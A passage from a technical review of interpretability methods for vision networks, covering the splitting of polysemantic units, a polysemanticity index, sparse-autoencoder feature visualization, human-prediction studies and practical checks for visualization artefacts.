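The method computes the contribution vector for each of the unit's strongest responses and scales it to length 1, so that only the pattern of contributions matters, not their strength. It then clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters itself and can leave out isolated points. It also gives each point a confidence score for belonging to its cluster. The average of a cluster's vectors, weighted by these scores, represents one concept.

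Next, the method divides the unit's weights among new subunits, one per cluster. For each upstream unit $j$, it compares the sizes of the $j$th entries in the cluster averages. If one cluster's entry is clearly larger than the rest, its subunit receives the whole weight $W_j$. If several clusters have similarly large entries that clearly exceed the rest, their subunits split the weight equally. If no cluster or group of clusters stands out, all subunits receive equal parts. For a unit like channel 55, a fur detector in the preceding layer might feed the cat and fox subunits but not the car subunit.

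How clear the lead must be depends on a margin $\rho$. A group of subunits $S$ wins weight $j$ if

$$\rho\,\min_{c\in S}|r_j^{(c)}| > \max_{c'\notin S}|r_j^{(c')}|,$$

where $r_j^{(c)}$ is the entry for cluster $c$. With $\rho=0.5$, for example, every winner's entry must be more than twice as large as any loser's. The program tries 20 values of $\rho$ and keeps the one for which the subunits respond most to their own clusters and least to the others.

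In the example with the dog and the car, suppose that a fifth upstream unit detects grass, has a weight of 1 and contributes equally to both clusters. The dog subunit then has the weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5) and the car subunit has (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5). A picture of a dog on grass with the upstream activations (3, 2, 0, 0, 2) gives 6 for the dog subunit and 1 for the car subunit, which add up to the original response of 7. The car subunit responds to this picture because the grass unit contributes to both subunits.

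The subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, and their biases add up to the original bias. For every image, the subunits' outputs therefore add up to the unit's response before the activation function. Bağcı and colleagues present this exactness as the main advantage over methods that only approximate the network. However, it isn't evidence that the subunits stand for real concepts, because a random division of the weights would add up just as exactly.

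### How well the subunits separate concepts

The evidence for the concepts comes from other measurements. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several sparse autoencoders on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They limited each method to eight times as many subunits as original units where the method allowed it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the original activity from them.

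The coherence score in the table measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a unit are. The simulation score measures how well a one-concept description of a unit predicts its activation over the whole image collection. Three vision-language models also rated the coherence of the most strongly activating images, and their ratings gave a ranking of 12 methods. The last column shows how much of the variation in the original activity each method preserves.

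| Method | Coherence | Simulation | Rank among 12 | Activity preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 10 | 48% |
| Semi-NMF, a linear method | 51.2 | 25.7 | 1 | 57% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 4 | 85% |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 3 | 90% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 2 | 100% |

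DUNE clearly improves on the original units. Its simulation score is only about one point higher than the archetypal autoencoder's, with a standard deviation of 0.85 between DUNE runs. Repeated runs of DUNE on the same data also produced more similar subunits than repeated runs of any of the autoencoders.

These scores rise with any split that makes the images more alike, even if the parts are related. If a method divided a bell pepper unit into one subunit for red peppers and one for green peppers, each subunit's images would be more alike than the original unit's. A higher score therefore can't distinguish one varied concept from several unrelated ones. Bağcı and colleagues named the concepts by hand for the two units they show in detail, one with two subunits and one with four.

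A further experiment tested whether the parts have separate effects on later computation. It applied DUNE to the image network in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures in words. The experiment identified the subunits that favoured the answer "yes" to questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and pushed their activations below zero. The model then tended to leave the cake out of its caption while still mentioning other objects. At several rates of removal, it kept more of those other objects than it did after interventions on original units or on autoencoder features. This is stronger evidence of separate parts than similar-looking photographs are, because changing one part left much of the rest of the caption intact.

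### A score for polysemanticity

Splitting every unit in a network takes time, so a score that identifies units likely to mix unrelated concepts would be useful. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposed one and tested it on ResNet-50. The method took the 50 image patches that most activated each channel, described each patch with CLIP, and used k-means to divide them into two to five clusters.

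Three quantities make up the index. One measures how well separated the clusters are, one how closely they match the class labels of the photographs, and one how clearly each cluster fits a single name from a list of words. Any of them can be above zero by chance. To correct for this, Gupta and Kumar recomputed each quantity 20 times on data altered so as to remove the structure in question, for example by shuffling the cluster labels. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these 20 values, a raw score $s$ becomes

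$$\hat{s}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s-\mu)/\sigma)}.$$

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, and a much higher score approaches 1. The index is the product of the three rescaled scores, so it is 0.125 when all three are at chance.

Gupta and Kumar report that the index distinguished real channels from altered data almost perfectly in a late block, where a randomly chosen real channel had a higher index than a randomly chosen altered one 98.7% of the time. In an earlier block, the figure was 94.0%. Channels in the late block also scored higher on the index overall, which Gupta and Kumar took as a sign that polysemanticity increases with depth.

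The correction for cluster separation, as described, can't produce the result that Gupta and Kumar report. To remove the structure, they rotated all 50 CLIP descriptions together. A rotation leaves every distance between the descriptions unchanged, as the paper notes, and the separation score depends only on those distances. The rotated data should therefore give the same score as the real data, and the corrected value should stay near 0.5. Yet the paper reports that this value alone distinguished real channels from altered ones perfectly.

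The part that measures names has a different weakness, in that it never compares the clusters with one another. For each cluster, it computes only how much better the best-fitting name fits than the second-best. Two clusters that both clearly match "spoon" would therefore score as highly as a cluster of spoons and a cluster of dogs.

The rankings were also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking of channels. For the names, changing the text model gave a correlation of about 0.21. The index may help find candidates for closer study, but these results don't support using it to count polysemantic units or compare layers.

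Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch of a photograph that most activated each channel. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 of the channel's typical range. A patch from an unrelated channel lowered it, as expected, but so did a patch from the channel's other cluster.

They interpreted this as proof that the channel detects the features of a particular cluster. But the result is odd for a polysemantic channel, because patches from both clusters strongly activate it, so either should work as a replacement. Perhaps the new patch clashed with its surroundings, or the clusters differed in how strongly they activated the channel. Reporting the activation for patches from each cluster on a plain background would help decide between these explanations.

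### When separate pathways serve one concept

All the methods based on contributions make the reasonable assumption that different concepts reach a unit through different upstream units. But a single concept can also reach a unit through several upstream units. In the pooled model of a complex cell, for example, stripes in different positions excite the cell through different inputs, and researchers call this invariance rather than polysemanticity.

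Suppose eight simple cells have preferred phases 45° apart and every weight is 1. The pooled response stays above 92% of its maximum at every phase, but the contribution vectors change much more. For stripes at two of the preferred phases, the cosine between the contribution vectors is 0.71 if the phases are 45° apart, 0.25 if they are 90° apart, and 0 if they are opposite. With Hesse and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, a test on phases 90° apart would classify the pooling cell as polysemantic.

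The full range of stimuli shows the difference, because neighbouring phases share inputs and their contribution vectors therefore form a closed ring without gaps, whereas those of dogs and cars in the earlier example form two separate groups. A density-based method such as HDBSCAN has a fair chance of keeping the ring together if the images cover all phases evenly, but K-means would split it into as many clusters as the user requested. If the collection contained only two opposite phases, any method would find two groups. Generating images between the groups and measuring the unit's response, as studies of invariance do, would show whether the gap is in the unit or in the collection.

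Even a real gap doesn't prove that the concepts are unrelated. The grocery store unit responds to both shop fronts and rows of fruit. These probably activate it through different upstream units, and few photographs fall between the two, but people see both as parts of one concept. We can't determine that by measuring the unit's inputs.

A unit's effect on later layers can help distinguish the two cases. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a unit stands for "blue" only if changing its activation moves the network's output towards or away from things connected with blue. To apply this test to channel 55, one could raise its activation artificially and see which classes become more likely. If cats, foxes and cars all did, the network would be using the channel for several purposes. If only one kind of class did, the other facets might be accidental.

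Similar contributions can also be misleading. Suppose that a unit in the preceding layer already responds to both dogs and cars, and that the unit under study gets all its input from that unit. The contribution vectors for dogs and cars are then both (5, 0, 0, 0), and their cosine is 1, although dogs and cars are unrelated. Examining only the preceding layer's contributions can't reveal the mixture, because it arose earlier. Dreyer and colleagues suggested clustering whole circuits, which extend over several layers, as a next step.

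### Visualizing the features of a sparse autoencoder

Another way to deal with mixed units is to optimize an image for a single feature of an autoencoder that has separated the layer's concepts, instead of for a unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, by Adam Szokalski and Mateusz Modrzejewski, compares the two approaches in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Optimizing for raw channels produced the jumbled animal parts and seed-dependent noise described earlier.

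Autoencoder features gave more recognizable pictures. One feature produced a human figure from several random seeds, and the photographs and paintings that activated it also contained people. Other features produced roses, cables or the foam of a waterfall. The human feature was less clear at one of the three stages of image generation where it was often active. The pictures there were plain and activated it only weakly.

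Optimizing for the most interesting feature produced fine coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at every stage tested. The images in the collection that activated it had no object or texture in common, so someone looking at them might have called the feature polysemantic, but they were all composed along the same diagonal. The repeated optimized picture revealed one abstract property behind varied examples, as the goggles might for the CaffeNet unit. The interpretation is more secure for the diagonal because the arrangement is plainly visible in the examples once one knows to look for it.

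The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder, although Szokalski and Modrzejewski present it that way. They tuned the settings separately for each approach. Raw channels had two smoothing steps that the features didn't, while the features had an extra penalty that kept the optimized values in a normal range. Tuning each approach for its best result is fair, but it makes it unclear how much of the improvement comes from the settings. One feature's picture looked like a muddy crowd until stronger regularization turned it into cables, so a raw channel with a poor picture may also have a better one that the search didn't find.

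The starting image also matters. Both approaches began from an image that Stable Diffusion generated while the researchers amplified the channel or feature. Without this starting image, both produced only noise. Some of the content may therefore come from the image generator, although the starting images for the diagonal feature showed no diagonal structure.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the pictures by eye and selected a few features as examples, so we can't tell from their study how often features give clearer pictures than channels. The measurements on DINOv2 suggest that this depends on the autoencoder. The basic autoencoder's features were less coherent than the original units, while most of the newer autoencoders had more coherent features.

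An autoencoder feature is a direction across the whole layer rather than a single unit, so a picture of roses for one feature doesn't show which units respond to roses or what else those units respond to. The feature may itself have several facets, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski acknowledge, so it may need a diverse set of pictures too.

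## Tests of whether diverse sets inform and can be trusted

A diverse set is informative if people who study it can predict how the unit responds to other images, regardless of whether the pictures look varied and sensible. Between 2020 and 2023, three studies by overlapping groups of researchers in Tübingen measured how well people make such predictions.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one from the top of a channel's activation range and one from the bottom, alongside nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least. The participant had to pick the photograph that also activated the channel strongly, so guessing would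 be right 50% of the time. The references were either optimized images or other photographs.

In a test on 45 channels, ten people who knew such networks chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with the same setup, 23 people chose correctly on 80 channels 72% of the time with optimized images and 91% with photographs. Laypeople did about as well as experts, and channels chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

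Borowski and colleagues used a diversity term to produce the nine optimized images. Their second experiment also included trials that showed only one strongly activating image, where accuracy was 64% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. The full arrangement raised accuracy by 8 points for optimized images and 18 for photographs. This is the closest any of the three studies came to testing diverse sets against single images, but the number of images and their diversity changed together, because the diversity term was used only when several images were shown. Nine images from ordinary restarts would have been the right comparison, since several similar pictures may already help people ignore the noise in each one.

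The diversity term may even have lowered some scores. One channel in the early layer mixed3a seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. This was clear in the photographs, but the lines in the optimized images appeared to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues suspected that the diversity term was partly responsible, along with settings they had not adjusted for each layer.

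The averages also hide large differences between channels. For one channel in mixed4d, four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimized images and nine with photographs. For one in mixed5b, the result was the reverse. Ten answers per channel are too few for firm conclusions, but optimized images may be more helpful than photographs for understanding some channels.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

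The first task can reward a wrong interpretation. If a channel detects birds and most birds sit on branches, someone who believes it detects branches will still choose the right photograph. Reference photographs may therefore do well partly because they show what usually appears beside the thing that activates the channel.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that depends more on understanding what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a covered square 40% as wide as the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

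The study used 18 channels of GoogLeNet and 50 crowd workers for each type of reference. One group saw nine optimized images, again produced with a diversity term, and another saw nine photographs. Other groups saw a mixture of both, photographs blurred outside the most important patch, or no references.

Accuracy was 67% with optimized images, between 66% and 67% with the other references, and 60% with no references. The simple rule of keeping the main object visible, which ignores the references, would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better, so careless workers don't explain the low scores.

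*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates causes from their surroundings better than photographs do, but people's answers showed no advantage for optimized images. The large square may hide part of the advantage, because when it covers both a bird and a branch, knowing precisely what activates the unit doesn't help. The study always showed nine references, so it didn't test whether one optimized image would have worked as well.

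### More networks and harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the first task again with nine networks, 767 units (mostly whole channels) and more than 1,900 crowd workers. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. The researchers also made optimized images for seven of the networks, and these were less helpful than photographs in all seven. They left out the two vision transformers because the usual method gave incoherent pictures. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

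This study set the strength of the diversity term separately for each channel. The program first optimized a batch of images without the term and checked that they activated the channel more than any photograph did. It then searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the channel at least as much as the strongest photograph. The best weight varied greatly, sometimes between two channels of the same layer, which is further evidence that a weight tuned for one channel doesn't suit others.

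The rule guarantees a strong response compared with photographs, but it may permit a much weaker response than optimization can achieve. Borowski and colleagues found that their optimized images activated GoogLeNet's channels about ten times as much as the strongest photographs did. If that ratio held in the other networks, a batch could lose about 90% of its activation and still pass, whereas Cadena and colleagues allowed a loss of 10%. The sets may therefore have contained many additions that contributed little to the channel's activation. The 2023 study does not report testing people on the batches made without the diversity term, so the effect of these additions is unknown.

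For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task harder by keeping the same references but choosing two less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were optimized images. A set of images that excite a channel very strongly may therefore be a poor guide to what excites it moderately.

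Zimmermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that the harder photographs showed a different kind of behaviour from the references, because activations had a smooth distribution with a single peak. But a single peak doesn't rule out several facets. If two facets are equally common and their activations are normally distributed with the same spread, the combined distribution has one peak whenever their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. The mixture of facets can also change with the level of activation. For example, CLIP's unit for regions of Africa responds most strongly to flags and names but moderately to people.

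### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used two tests to measure how well people understand features of six vision transformers, analysing 13,400 responses from 377 people. In one test, people predicted where in a new image a feature would respond, and in the other they described what it represents. The networks ranked similarly on both tests. Four widely used general-purpose networks, including DINOv3 and CLIP, were consistently harder to understand than networks of the same size trained on labelled images.

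The location test would suit diverse sets well. Someone who has seen an eye in one picture could mark the eyes in new photographs, and researchers could check those marks against the network's responses.

Automated scores would let researchers test many more units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes computable measures of clarity, polysemanticity and other properties, and reports correlations above 0.74 with human judgments. Such scores can partly replace human ratings, but a clear picture can still mislead. The same caution applies to the clarity ratings in the 2026 pilot by Zhou and colleagues, whose raters didn't predict any activations.

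Researchers could measure the effect of diversity itself by comparing three groups of participants. The first group would see a single optimized image, the second would see several images from ordinary restarts, and the third would see a diverse set matched to the second group's in size and activation. All three groups would then predict the unit's responses to photographs that span several levels of activation.

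### How networks process optimized images

People may struggle with optimized images because these images excite a unit differently than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* with the class units of GoogLeNet. For each unit, they compared the activations that its optimized image produced in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class.

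The test used rank correlation, which measures whether a layer's activations have a similar order for two images. The scores were rescaled so that 1 means an optimized image and a photograph are as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as photographs of different classes. Similarity was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Most of the network therefore processed the optimized image of a cat no more like a photograph of a cat than it would a photograph of a pizza.

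Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports a strong warning, but perhaps not so general a conclusion. An optimized image usually has odd colours and no ordinary background, and the comparison includes every activation in a layer, whether or not it affects the class unit. Comparing upstream contributions to that unit instead would show whether the difference remains in the activations that affect it. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features may differ, but expected more similarity in the layers that detect parts of objects.

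A diverse set could improve the match somewhat, because a photograph of a green pepper would resemble the green pepper in the set. But all the images come from the same kind of search with the same regularizer, so adding more doesn't remove the unnatural features they share.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that the most probable point of a high-dimensional distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample. Suppose that each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image varies independently around grey, with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image is plain grey, yet practically every sample lies at a distance of about 388 from it. Showing images from several peaks doesn't solve this problem, because each image can still be unlike a typical sample.

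Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualizations almost at will. They made class units of GoogLeNet produce the pictures of unrelated classes, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 channels of one layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. A larger set of visualizations offers little protection, because the same alteration can affect all of them. Photographs could reveal the mismatch, although Geirhos and colleagues note that an adversary can manipulate those too.

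### What a set of images cannot guarantee

Even in an unaltered network, the images that produce the highest and lowest responses say little about the responses in between. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for an ideal case in which the visualization gives the best image, the worst image and the exact responses to both, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Someone who knows nothing else can predict the midpoint for every new image and will never be wrong by more than

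$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

No prediction method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any method and any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same best and worst images for which the method is wrong by at least this much. No method can guarantee that it will correctly predict whether the response to a new image will be nearer the maximum or the minimum, either. Knowing that the network was trained to fit its data doesn't help.

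The theorem covers one best and one worst image, but the same reasoning applies to larger sets. If nothing limits how abruptly the unit's response can change, even knowing its responses to nine thousand images does not determine its response to the next one.

More images help if the response is known to change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between images. An image at distance $d$ from a member of the set with activation $a_i$ then has an activation of at least $a_i-Ld$, so a more varied set gives information about more of the space.

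However, the covered regions are small. In the robust ResNet50 that Tausani and colleagues studied, changes with an average distance of 72 reduced the activation by 111% of its maximum, so $L$ must be at least about 0.015 of the maximum per unit of distance. Around an image that reaches the maximum, the activation is therefore guaranteed to stay at or above half the maximum only within a distance of about 32, while two images can be up to 388 apart.

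These are worst cases, and the 82% accuracy in the first experiment shows that real units are often more predictable, at least for photographs at the extremes. But being confident in a particular interpretation requires measurements on images outside the set.

A larger set of pictures makes some mistakes less likely, because it can show that a feature in one picture isn't needed to activate the unit, or that the unit has a second facet. It doesn't make the pictures more natural or show what activates the unit moderately.

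### Checking an eye that appears in one of four images

Suppose a diverse set for a channel consists of four pictures of fur, one of which also contains an eye. The eye may be a facet of the channel, or the diversity term may have added it to make the picture different. Five checks can help decide which.

The first test is to measure the activation of every image separately, since an average can hide a weak one. Suppose only one of four pictures contains an eye, surrounded by fur. If that picture reaches only 40% of the activation of an ordinary optimized image, it is weak evidence about what most strongly activates the channel. At 92%, the picture does activate the channel strongly, but the fur may have produced nearly all of the response. If the other three pictures also activate the channel strongly, the channel doesn't need an eye to respond.

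The second check is to optimize another batch without the diversity term, keeping everything else the same. If eyes appear there too, the diversity term can't be their only cause, although the regularizer might be. If no eyes appear, the diversity term may have added an irrelevant detail, or it may have found a facet that ordinary restarts miss, which is its purpose.

Repeating the search with the diversity term from new random starts shows whether the eye was an accident of one start. If a quarter of batches contained eyes, the chance that ten new batches would all lack them is only about 6%. If eyes appear often, they are not an accident, but they could still be a systematic artefact, because adding an eye may lower the similarity penalty every time. Testing a network with random weights doesn't rule out such an artefact either, since it tests whether training produced the variety.

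Photographs that separate the two features provide independent evidence. A dog's face has both fur and eyes, so a strong response to it does not show whether either feature activates the channel on its own. Better examples are eyes without fur, such as those of fish or people, and fur without eyes, such as a dog's back. If eyes without fur activate the channel about as strongly as fur without eyes, then eyes are a facet for natural images too, not only for optimized ones. The test should include photographs from the middle of the activation range, because the few strongest may all show fur. It should compare activations with those of other photographs, since an optimized image can activate the channel ten times as strongly as any photograph.

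The most direct check is to remove the eye and measure the activation again. The eye can be replaced with the average colour of its pixels, the method Zimmermann and colleagues used for the covered squares in their 2021 study. Covering a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture provides a comparison. The following invented measurements, where 100 is the activation of an ordinary optimized image, show why the comparison is needed.

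| Picture | If the diversity term added the eye | If eyes are a facet |
|---|---|---|
| With the eye | 92 | 92 |
| Eye covered | 91 | 83 |
| Equal patch of fur covered | 82 | 83 |
| Eye alone on grey | 1 | 9 |
| Equal patch of fur alone on grey | 10 | 9 |

In the last column, covering the eye reduces the channel's activation by about a tenth. The reduction is small because the activation is an average over all positions. Covering a patch of fur of the same size has the same effect, so the eye contributes as much as the fur does. In the middle column, the eye contributes almost nothing.

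Covering the eye may not change a single unit's response even if eyes activate the unit, because the fur alone may be enough. Showing the eye alone tests whether eyes also activate it. Whatever fills the covered area can also create edges that affect the response, so the measurement is worth repeating with a different filling.

Covering a patch takes only one more pass through the network, while optimizing a single batch in the 2023 study took two to 90 minutes. So it makes sense to measure and cover first, and to repeat the search only if the answer is still unclear.

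Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm an interpretation. In this example, the set and the checks might suggest that the channel detects fur, with or without eyes. To confirm this, one could take twenty new pairs of photographs, including some from the middle of the channel's activation range, and predict which photograph in each pair activates it more. Random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.
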